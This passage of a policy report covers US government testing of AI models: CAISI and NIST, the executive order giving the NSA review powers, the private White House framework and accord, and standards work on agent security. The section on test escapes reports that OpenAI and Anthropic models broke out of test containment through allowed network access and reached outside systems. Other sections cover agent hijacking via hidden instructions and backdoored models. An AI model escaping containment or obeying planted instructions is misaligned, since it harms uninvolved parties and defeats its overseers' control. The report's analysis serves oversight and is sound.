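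The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this probably overstates how much less open companies became. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators (Stanford University, 2025), and Stanford CRFM explains that the researchers also made several of them harder to satisfy. Still, some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025.

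### Do templates improve disclosure?

The index provides some evidence that companies disclose more when they receive a structured request. In 2023, the researchers relied on what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. In 2024, they asked companies to submit reports on the same 100 indicators, and the average rose to 58. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of this was easy to provide, such as a statement that a company hadn't used human labor to create training data, but several companies also revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used.

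The improvement depended on companies' willingness to take part. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than the others, perhaps because they are more open or because they put more effort into finding information that earns points.

Templates could also help the companies. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest that staff who write down which situations their tests covered may notice some they forgot. That is plausible, but staff would have to think about the template while they can still change the tests, because filling it in the day before release won't help much.

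*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) found that about 754,000 of the 2.3 million models on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, had no model card. That is about a third. The study also compared existing cards with the templates in NIST's 2025 outline. Among 39 of the most popular models, 54% had at least one heading similar to one in the template for models, compared with 35% of 92 more typical models.

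In the sample of typical models, the similarity of a card's wording to NIST's templates was only weakly correlated with how often people downloaded the model (0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among the most popular models, the correlation was practically zero. Even the weak correlation doesn't show that better cards attract users, because a company with a popular model can also put more time into its card.

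Bajcsy and Keyrouz measured the cards' headings and words, not their accuracy or completeness. Among the most common words were "information", "needed" and "optional". Hugging Face's standard template puts "More Information Needed" in empty fields, so many of these cards are probably unfinished forms. Even a blank form can share many words with NIST's templates. If websites ranked models by this similarity, developers could improve their ranking by copying the headings.

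It will be difficult to find out whether NIST's templates do better. Lane (2024) warned in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards*, a paper written for NIST, that companies that adopt a standard may differ from those that don't. If adopters are more open, they may have been more open before they adopted it. Comparing the same companies before and after adoption would help, if researchers also account for other changes, such as new laws.

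NIST has invited organizations to try the templates and share what they learn. In such a trial, an outside team could pick a few entries at random from each card and compare them with the developer's records. This would take more work than counting completed fields, but it would show how many of the entries are true.

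## Who decides what is tested and published

Much of what outsiders know about an AI model depends on someone deciding to publish it. When NIST's center tests a model under a voluntary agreement, the developer can withdraw, which gives the developer some influence over what the center tests, when, and how much becomes public. The government also has reasons to withhold results or to favor some questions over others. In 2026 the White House gave the most sensitive decisions to the National Security Agency (NSA) and wrote testing rules that it showed only to selected companies.

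### What each side can hold back

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in five weeks. It could give the center a version without safeguards today, or a version with safeguards in three weeks. It could also agree to hacking tests but ask the center to leave the biology tests for the next model. The center's staff can object, but they have no legal power to insist, and they will want the company's help again in a few months. This can affect the tests even if the company makes no threats.

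The public record shows only small signs that companies influence what is tested and published. In 2024, OpenAI gave the institutes an early version of o1, which limited what they could learn. Gray Swan left the names of seven models out of its published results at the developers' request. Neither case shows that a company suppressed a bad result. But NIST hasn't said in its announcements whether a company can object to publication, so outsiders probably wouldn't know if a company had suppressed one.

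The government's most obvious reason for secrecy is safety, since a detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help criminals choose which model to use. Intelligence agencies may also want to use that ability themselves, and an agency that finds a model good at breaking into foreign networks has little reason to announce it. The Congressional Research Service notes that early access gives agencies time to examine a model for offensive as well as defensive uses.

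There is also a political reason, since the center's duties include promoting American AI and looking for flaws in adversaries' systems. A critical report on a Chinese model serves both purposes, but one on an American model could embarrass an administration that has promised not to hold the industry back.

Companies may not feel entirely free to refuse a test, either, after seeing how the government treated Anthropic in two disputes that weren't about refusing one. Earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The administration also made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

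### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a plan to have the Pentagon test the safety of AI models used by federal, state and local governments. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) linked the change of attitude to Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software.

The order that President Trump signed on June 2 created a voluntary process instead, and only for models with advanced hacking abilities. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model, but the final text allows up to 30. That text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives NIST a minor part:

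| Task | Who is responsible | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Develop classified tests of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Consulted through the Commerce Department |
| Decide which models count as "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | Not named among those consulted |
| Design a voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted through the Commerce Department |
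| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Not named |

For a developer that takes part, the process is meant to work as follows:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the NSA decides, using the classified tests and a classified threshold.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which might include banks or power companies that want to repair their systems before criminals get the same tool.
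4. The developer and the government choose these partners together.
5. The developer releases the model. The order rules out using this process to create a compulsory license or permit.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. If the public release follows a month later, the government gets access about two months before the public does. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. A developer could comply by offering three days, although testers might need most of that time just to get their software working.

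The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon wouldn't be covered if it were mediocre at hacking. NIST's center can still test such a model under its own agreements.

Keeping the tests and threshold secret helps prevent developers from training their models to score just below the limit, and foreign governments from learning which abilities worry American officials most. But it also prevents outsiders from noticing that the threshold is too high or that a test is faulty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Such mistakes are quite likely, since NIST's own center needed several rounds of corrections to get its tests of o1 working.

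The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and doesn't mention publishing them.

### The June restrictions on CAISI

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI, as the center was then called, to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's account of the story, the officials, who included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, did so because of growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government.

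The same story described a disagreement inside the administration, with some officials thinking the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI the week before. A White House spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda a "whole-of-government effort" but did not confirm or deny the pause.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, responded to the report by writing to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the NSA's expertise but asks the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its own research where possible. Budd argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His letter cites the newspaper, so it isn't separate evidence that the pause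 took place.

Any pause was short or didn't apply to Chinese models. CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 17, 38 days after the newspaper's report, and its joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on July 23. Both came out before the order's August 1 deadline for the new tests and framework, and included detailed results on hacking, which supposedly worried officials most. NIST later added an entry on GLM-5.3 to its list of updates.

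All three of these models are Chinese, and the assessments include American models only as comparisons. One innocent explanation is that CAISI has no confidentiality agreement to respect when it downloads a Chinese model's weights. Another possible reason is that publishing bad news about a competitor is politically easier. The public gets more detailed government reports on Chinese models than on the American models that most Americans use.

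This was largely true before June as well. The most detailed government reports on American models before release were still those from 2024 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. For unreleased American models, the restrictions therefore threatened reports that had already become rare.

### Models that escaped during tests

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached computer systems outside the tests that were supposed to contain them. These incidents showed that running a test could harm people who had nothing to do with it, whereas evaluators had mostly worried about getting a wrong answer.

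Anyone who runs hacking tests therefore has to put containment before realism. CAISI had let agents install software and visit approved websites during such tests. Agents could also use these connections to escape the test environment, so testers now have a stronger reason to provide copies of the software and websites on a closed network. Testers also have to attack the environment themselves before they put a capable model inside it, and they need someone who can stop a run at any hour. This work takes time from a review that may last only 30 days.

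The incidents also showed that government reviews can come too late. A test shortly before release can protect customers, but it can't protect another company if the model breaks into that company's computers while its developer is still testing it. The June order lets a developer consult the government about a model "under development," but it ties the period of government access to release.

It also wasn't clear whom a company had to tell about an AI incident. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Congress had passed no law on what counts as an AI incident or who should investigate one, and that state laws didn't cover what had happened at Hugging Face. In the European Union, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to regulators.

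### The framework that the White House kept private

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. The tests are meant to measure models' hacking abilities before wider release, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order had classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so many people expected to be able to read the framework. A White House official replied that the government doesn't have to "broadcast" something just because it is unclassified.

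The next day, officials presented the framework at a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that several of these companies hadn't seen any details before the meeting. This seems to conflict with the earlier comments on a draft, but the companies may have seen only the draft. Attendees couldn't scan or photograph the document, and some later worked from memory.

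Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation knew nothing about the framework's contents. A small developer might have to decide whether to join without having read the program's rules on confidentiality and intellectual property, or knowing whether its model was covered. One source told Axios that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling the industry "you know what I mean". A definition that vague may be workable for three companies that talk to officials every week, but it gives a new company little help.

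The framework didn't include a way for companies to report incidents publicly, even though the White House finished it only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Sources also said it was unclear how companies should contact the government and who would review the models.

On October 13, when the framework was still unpublished, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The label is debatable because the order expressly rules out licensing. But if companies come to believe they will face trouble for releasing a model without a review, the review could work much like a license, without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally include.

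Conner also asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters for the joint tests with the UK, which have depended on both governments having access to the models. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and the UK didn't reply.

#### NIST's center beside the NSA

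On paper, the NSA decides in secret which models are covered, while NIST's center (now CAISSI) leads unclassified evaluations of a wider range of risks.

In practice the jobs overlap. CAISSI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and the NSA belongs to the task force that CAISSI chairs. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already taking place. A developer whose new model is good at hacking could therefore face a separate review of that ability by each agency, or one joint review. The published documents don't specify which, but they give the final say on whether a model is covered to someone outside NIST.

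The NSA's participation is valuable because it knows how governments attack computer networks and can compare a model's methods with classified ones that NIST's staff might never see. But the NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it has more reason than a measurement agency to keep a discovery secret. If NIST had a larger role, its tradition of publishing its methods would help offset that incentive.

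### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported, each company agreed to:

- introduce "robust internal controls"
- have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work
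- set up a committee of its board of directors to consider the auditors' reports.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to systems, presumably a response to the summer's incidents.

An audit of controls is different from a test of a model. Suppose a developer requires two managers to approve any test in which an agent can reach the internet. An auditor would check whether two managers approved each test. NIST's center would put the agent in a simulated network and see whether it broke out. The company could pass the audit even if both managers routinely approved dangerous tests, or fail it even if its model was harmless. Audits are still useful because they can cover the months of development that a test before release misses.

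The auditors' reports go to the company's board. Directors can act on them faster than a government could, but they have a duty to shareholders, who may want the model released. Rugaber and colleagues don't mention any duty to publish the reports or to give them to NIST.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Unless that happens, a company that ignores them risks damaging its reputation and its relations with the White House, but it does not risk a fine.

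Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord left room for innovation in safety as well as in AI's abilities. But Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was skeptical of relying so heavily on self-policing and pointed to the recent break-ins. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to, so signing may have changed less than the ceremony suggested.

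### Leadership, money and workload

Chris Fall stepped down as CAISI's director after three months, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported the resignation on July 21, eleven days before the government was due to finish the framework. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became CAISI's acting head. A company's negotiators can easily outlast a director who stays three months, and an acting head who also runs the rest of NIST has less time to argue with them.

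The bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June would authorize $20 million a year for the center. A rough calculation gives an idea of how far that would go:

1. The center completed a little over 40 evaluations between its first public test of an unreleased model, in October 2024, and May 2026, or about two a month.
2. At that rate it would complete about 25 a year.
3. If it spent the whole $20 million on them, it would have about $800,000 for each.

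This might be enough for a set of automated tests, but the center also has to write guidelines, help with standards and represent the United States abroad. A large laboratory uplift study could cost much more than one evaluation's share. Authorized money isn't certain, because Congress has to appropriate it separately.

The number of models is likely to grow. If the five developers with agreements and Meta each released four major models a year, the center would have 24 to test. At 30 days each, it would be reviewing two at a time on average, but sometimes more, because developers often release models within days of one another to keep up with competitors. It would also be testing Chinese models and retesting models after developers repair flaws. The center would have to choose what to test, and the simplest choice is to reuse its existing tests, which developers are best prepared for.

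Other agencies have resource problems too. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that CISA has lost a third of its workforce under this administration, which has also pushed out almost every senior career official there. The White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by another $700 million, 35 times what the House bill would give NIST's center. The June order assigned CISA a share of the new testing work but relies on existing appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for some of the tasks.

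### Whether the law should require tests

The administration and the developers that signed the agreements favor voluntary testing. Their best evidence is the access testers have had. Companies have given them internal documents and models without safeguards, engineers have answered their questions every day, and OpenAI repaired two serious flaws within one business day. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it could not easily force the company's engineers to be helpful. Voluntary agreements can also change as quickly as the models do. Companies sometimes act without a law. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

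These examples come from companies that chose to cooperate, so they offer little evidence about companies that don't. The companies can also stop cooperating, particularly if a competitor is about to release a better model. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that voluntary reviews weren't enough and that Congress should make government review of advanced models mandatory (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley also wants mandatory reviews and introduced a bill in September 2025 that would have the Energy Department carry them out. Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Marsha Blackburn are co-sponsors.

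Several proposals in Congress deal with testing:

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 (Obernolte) | Write NIST's center into law, without power to regulate | Advanced by the House Science Committee in June 2026 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Require the Energy Department to review advanced AI systems | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) | Require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment | Introduced |
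| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 | Set out transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier models | Discussion draft |

None of these bills has become law. Any that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

A mandatory system would raise problems that a voluntary one can avoid. Congress would have to define which models need a test. If it used hacking scores, someone would have to test every model to find out which ones needed testing, and if it used training cost, it could miss a dangerous model that was cheap to train. Congress would also have to decide whether an agency could block a model's release after a bad result, which would make the law a licensing system. If the developer could release the model anyway, the law would mainly produce information, and many of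 the objections that opponents of licensing raise about delay wouldn't apply.

Companies might also become less open with testers who could punish them, but regulators in other industries deal with this by separating investigators from the people who impose penalties. Congress could do something similar by requiring companies to submit their most capable models while leaving NIST's center without regulatory power. The center could then get a model without the company's consent, but it would still need the company's cooperation to learn how the safeguards work.

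Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, calls for more than mandatory testing. He argues that the country needs strong legal liability and regulation, and has to change the competition between developers that leads to unsafe decisions. Companies that had to pay for the damage their models caused would have a reason to look for flaws themselves. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the victims would have to prove that the model caused it.

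### How much to publish

On September 9, a coalition of 28 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the framework. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but argued that it has a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of the process. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, also criticized the decision to keep the framework private.

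The coalition's argument about competition is especially persuasive. If only the largest developers know the rules, they can design their models and schedules to fit them, while a small or open-source developer may learn them too late. The White House also sent the large companies a draft of the rules, and they returned it with changes. Those changes may have made the rules more practical, but smaller competitors had no chance to object. The coalition also pointed out that Congress can't easily write a good law on AI testing without seeing how the administration already does it.

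Officials can make a good case for hiding test questions, jailbreaks and facts about an unreleased model, because disclosing them could help attackers and make developers more reluctant to share secrets. The case is much weaker for hiding rules about who may apply, how long a review takes or how a company can challenge a decision. In its face recognition tests, NIST has for years published its methods and each vendor's scores while keeping the photos secret.

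Publishing test results is harder than publishing the rules for testing. A developer might agree to a pre-release test only if it knows that a bad score won't be in the news the same day. One compromise would be to give the developer a fixed time to repair the flaws and then publish a short report, as security researchers commonly do with software. The two sides would have to agree on the deadline before the test, because afterward the company with the worst result would have the most reason to ask for a delay.

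### Who should check the models

Some proposals would give part of the work to outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do research for the government under long-term contracts. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers.

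The arrangement would resemble the government's approval of cloud computing services, in which outside assessors examine a product but federal officials make the final decision. The NSA would decide whether a model was covered after someone else had checked the evidence. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies can't currently tell what would qualify them for early access.

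The research centers would be independent of the companies, but less so of the government. A laboratory that gets most of its income from the Defense Department may hesitate to tell the NSA that the agency's test is faulty. Bringing in another organization would also take time and give more people access to a valuable model. The federation considers the delay and wider access manageable because the centers already have the contracts and facilities.

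The auditors in the White House Accord have the opposite weakness. They are meant to be independent, but if a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid losing the client. Financial auditing has the same problem, which the law partly addresses by having a public body inspect the auditors of listed companies. The accord's planned committee of ten could inspect AI auditors in the same way if it had its own staff and the right to see the auditors' work. An industry body could also share test methods between companies quickly, but its members would have to be willing to report competitors' failures and accept reports of their own.

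## How evaluation results become standards and purchasing rules

When testers show that hidden text can take over an email agent, the agent's developer may fix the flaw, but no one has to, and other developers can ignore the finding. The finding has a wider effect if a standards organization builds it into a standard or a large customer starts asking about it before buying.

### Results, guidelines, standards and legal requirements

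An invented rule about testing agents shows how these differ:

| | Example | Who issues it | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | "The agent obeyed hidden instructions in 30 of 100 attempts." | The testers | Nobody |
| NIST guideline | "Testers should report how often they tried each attack." | NIST | Nobody, unless a law, order or contract makes it binding |
| Voluntary consensus standard | "Testers shall try each attack at least 25 times." | A private standards organization | Anyone who claims to meet the standard |
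| Legal requirement | "Agents sold to this agency shall pass the test." | Congress, a regulator, or an agency through a contract | Everyone the law or contract covers |

NIST publishes guidelines under its own name and decides when to revise them. One is the TEVV-Athlon framework, on which NIST took comments until October 6, 2026. NIST is also preparing a standard on much the same subject, but it plans to give the draft to a private organization, which may change it.

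The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines "voluntary consensus" standards in Circular A-119, *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards*, an instruction to federal agencies. An organization that develops one must be open to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, follow published procedures and hear appeals. Its members must also reach consensus, which the circular defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. A committee can therefore publish a standard that one company dislikes, as long as it has fairly considered the company's objections.

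OMB counts definitions, test methods and sampling procedures as standards, so a document that explains how to count successful attacks could be a standard even if it doesn't set a pass mark.

Someone also has to show that a product meets the standard, a step called *conformity assessment*. This can be as simple as a supplier's declaration or as demanding as certification by an outside body. Two companies that claim to meet the same standard may therefore offer very different evidence.

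### Why private organizations write most standards

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which became law in March 1996, requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies, though the standards are voluntary for companies. An agency may use something else if a private standard would conflict with the law or be impractical, but its head must explain why to OMB, which reports these cases to Congress every year.

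OMB expects this policy to save the government the cost of writing its own standards and to draw on private expertise. It should also lower the price of what agencies buy, since suppliers can sell the same product to the government and other customers. Trade is another consideration, because US law forbids agencies from using standards in ways that create unnecessary obstacles to foreign commerce.

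Agencies still have a lot of freedom, because "impractical" includes cases where a standard wouldn't meet an agency's needs or would be less useful than another one. If no suitable private standard exists, an agency may write its own. This matters for AI testing, where there are often few standards to choose from. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) quotes a NIST plan that found "relatively few" measurement projects in the main international committee on AI standards. One existing technical specification, from 2022, covers how to measure the performance of systems that sort things into categories. It could help someone test a spam filter, but an agent that reads email and pays bills can fail in many more ways.

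The drawback of private standards is that many of the AI experts work for the companies whose products the standards will cover. A large developer can pay several employees to attend committee meetings for years, while a consumer group may struggle to send one. The rule against domination by a single interest helps, but the consumer group still has fewer people to send. OMB tells agencies to consider fees and other barriers to participation when they choose a standard, which happens after the committee has written it.

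### From a zero draft to a standard

NIST announced its Zero Drafts project in March 2025 to speed up this process and bring in people who don't usually write standards. Instead of starting with an empty page, a standards committee would receive a full draft that many outsiders had already commented on. The steps are as follows:

1. *Topic.* NIST proposes subjects and asks the public which are most urgent and what each draft should cover.
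2. *Outline.* NIST publishes a concept paper or outline for each subject it selects.
3. *Public input.* People comment by email or at listening sessions that outside organizations hold. Dunietz, in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a presentation by the head of NIST's AI standards group, also lists the NIST AI Consortium as a source of input.
4. *Draft.* NIST writes a full text and revises it after more comments.
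5. *Submission.* NIST sends the text to a standards organization as a proposal for a new project.
6. *Balloting.* If the organization accepts the project, its members revise the text and vote on it.

Voting rules differ between organizations. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the members are national standards bodies, and ANSI casts the American vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries that actively participate in the committee are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. NIST can't guarantee that a zero draft will get through this stage. It expects the text to change during formal standardization, and a committee could turn the project down.

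A zero draft lets some of the arguments happen before the committee first meets. NIST can learn early, for example, that a hospital and a chatbot developer disagree about what "validation" means. This may not save time overall, because committee members who took no part in the earlier discussions may want to repeat them, especially if they come from countries that don't want to adopt an American text.

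#### How far the testing draft has got

NIST initially offered four topics and chose two, documentation and TEVV. It left out technical measures against the risks of AI-generated content and a shared vocabulary for the parts of an AI system. It published an outline for the TEVV draft in July 2025, two months before the documentation outline. But the documentation draft was the project's first to come out in full, in July 2026, as ANSI reported in *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). At the end of that month, NIST still listed only an outline for TEVV.

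The TEVV draft may have taken longer partly because one of the consortium's six groups is working on it, and NIST didn't expect the consortium's activities to resume fully until August 2026. Testing is also a harder subject than documentation. Many developers already write model cards, so NIST could build on a common practice, but there is much less agreement on how to test an agent.

According to Lane, NIST's plan for international AI standards had listed TEVV "methods and metrics" among the most urgent topics. The zero draft prompted by that need has a narrower scope. It will provide a general framework for planning tests around an organization's own requirements and objectives, and NIST states that it won't focus on specific methods. NIST adjusted the scope of both drafts partly to avoid overlap with existing standards projects.

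The change makes agreement easier, because a bank and a carmaker can plan their tests in the same way even if they test different things. It also makes the standard less demanding. An insurance company that followed such a framework would probably have to write down what its email agent must never do and choose tests to match. But if it set easy objectives, it might meet the standard with a weak test.

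### From agent hijacking to security controls

US AISI's January 2025 study of agent hijacking is a useful example for tracing how evaluation results enter policy, because later federal documents refer to it. In the study, new attacks succeeded far more often than existing ones against the same model.

A year later, in January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites the study in its first footnote as research by CAISI staff that demonstrated the risk. The request covers attacks through hidden instructions, models with planted backdoors, and models that do harm without an attacker because they pursue the wrong goal. CAISI also asked how people could limit what an agent can reach and undo what it has done.

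In February, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its three parts are support for industry-led standards, support for open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* invited people to contribute by answering the January request or by responding to a separate NIST paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do.

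NIST's cybersecurity staff have meanwhile been working on *control overlays*. NIST has a large catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, which federal agencies use to protect their computer systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalog and adapts them to a particular kind of system. For example, the catalog includes the principle that users should have only the access they need. An overlay for email agents might apply this principle by letting an agent read attachments but not forward them without a person's approval.

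The documents support some of the links between these projects better than others:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking study to request for information | The request cites the study | Documented |
| Request to AI Agent Standards Initiative | The announcement names responses to the request as a way to inform the initiative | Documented |
| Hijacking study to overlays | The project lists three other NIST publications as sources, including the taxonomy of attacks, but not the study | Plausible |
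| Responses to overlays | Many commenters wanted overlays for agents, but NIST had already proposed them in August 2025 | Plausible for the content, but not for the decision to start |

Even a documented link shows only that officials used the earlier work. CAISI might have asked about agent security without the study, since outside researchers had also shown that agents were easy to hijack. The study could be linked to the overlays indirectly, through the second edition of the taxonomy, which US AISI staff helped write and which covers the same kind of attack.

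#### What the responses asked for

The request drew more than 80 substantive comments, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a summary for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. The most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of creating a new one. CAISI's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that ordinary cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting, and that security worries are holding back adoption.

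Many commenters considered hidden instructions the most serious threat and didn't trust the model alone to resist them. Several companies and an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, wanted software outside the model to enforce at least one fixed rule. For instance, a company could let its email agent suggest any payment while a separate program blocked every payment above $100. An attacker might still fool the model, but that wouldn't change the limit. This approach fits the results of the hijacking tests, in which testers kept finding new wording that worked.

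Commenters disagreed more about the details. Cognition AI, which makes a programming agent, wanted each agent to run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Containers are a lighter and more common way to separate programs, but Cognition considered them less safe because they share the core of one operating system. Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, far beyond what today's agents achieve. A standard that named one technique or number would settle such disputes, but it might exclude a better solution invented later.

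#### What exists so far

The overlays are behind schedule. NIST had hoped to publish the first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it instead released an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as a system that estimates whether a borrower will repay a loan. The project is also meant to cover chatbots, single agents, groups of agents, and controls for developers. When NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* announced the project's new name in October 2026, the predictive AI outline was still the only overlay text available for download.

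Almost two years after the hijacking study, its clearest documented effects on policy are a request for comments and an initiative that draws on the responses. The study may have influenced developers, who could use its attacks immediately, more than any official rule.

### Testing AI for federal buyers

Government agencies can examine what an AI system can do before a standard exists. In March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing and shared services for other federal agencies. The agreement supports USAi, a platform GSA launched in 2025 where federal agencies can try AI models from different companies for free. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the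 end of the year.

CAISI mainly provides methods and tools, while GSA and the other agencies evaluate the products. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists three things to test: performance, security and how well a system functions in users' real work. GSA says that CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and that the two agencies will write guidelines and checklists for others to use.

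Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits wants AI to summarize letters from applicants. Under this approach, a purchase might go as follows:

1. Staff use a benchmark to narrow ten models down to three.
2. They try the three on old letters in USAi and count how often each summary leaves out a deadline or a medical fact.
3. They check whether text hidden in a letter can change the summary.
4. The agency decides whether to buy, and which model.
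5. After the purchase, staff keep measuring errors, because applicants may start writing different letters and the supplier may update the model.

Neither agency announced a minimum score or a rule that the government may buy only models evaluated through USAi, so the purchasing agency still decides how to act on the results. If the best model missed a deadline in 8% of the letters it summarized, the purchasing agency could reject it, have a person check each summary, or buy it anyway.

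Testing could still affect sales, since a supplier that does badly on USAi may lose customers at dozens of agencies at once. But GSA also wants agencies to adopt AI faster, so the staff who run the tests may feel some pressure to find a product acceptable. Publishing the pass mark before each test would make the mark harder to lower afterward.

#### How a voluntary standard can become compulsory

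An agency can make a test binding by writing it into a contract. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act favors a private standard for this purpose if a suitable one exists, and OMB's circular counts referring to a standard in a purchase as a "use" of it. OMB could also set conditions for the whole government. It already issues policies on how agencies use and buy AI, and the White House (2025) announced revised versions in April 2025.

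Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that a NIST standard would stay voluntary for long even without such a rule. If an agent sends a customer's data to a criminal, a court may ask whether the company took reasonable care, and NIST's published advice would be the obvious benchmark. Insurers may ask the same question before selling a policy. A company could still legally ignore the standard, but it might pay more for insurance and find its lawsuits harder to win.

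This gives companies a reason to influence the text early. Wallsten and Oh Lam give the example of digital identities for AI agents, for which several companies promote their own technology. If NIST chose one design, every competitor would have to build around it. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think any company currently dominates the discussion, because the comments came from firms in many parts of the industry. The App Association, which represents small developers, warned NIST against assuming that every company has the resources of the largest ones.

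### What happens after release

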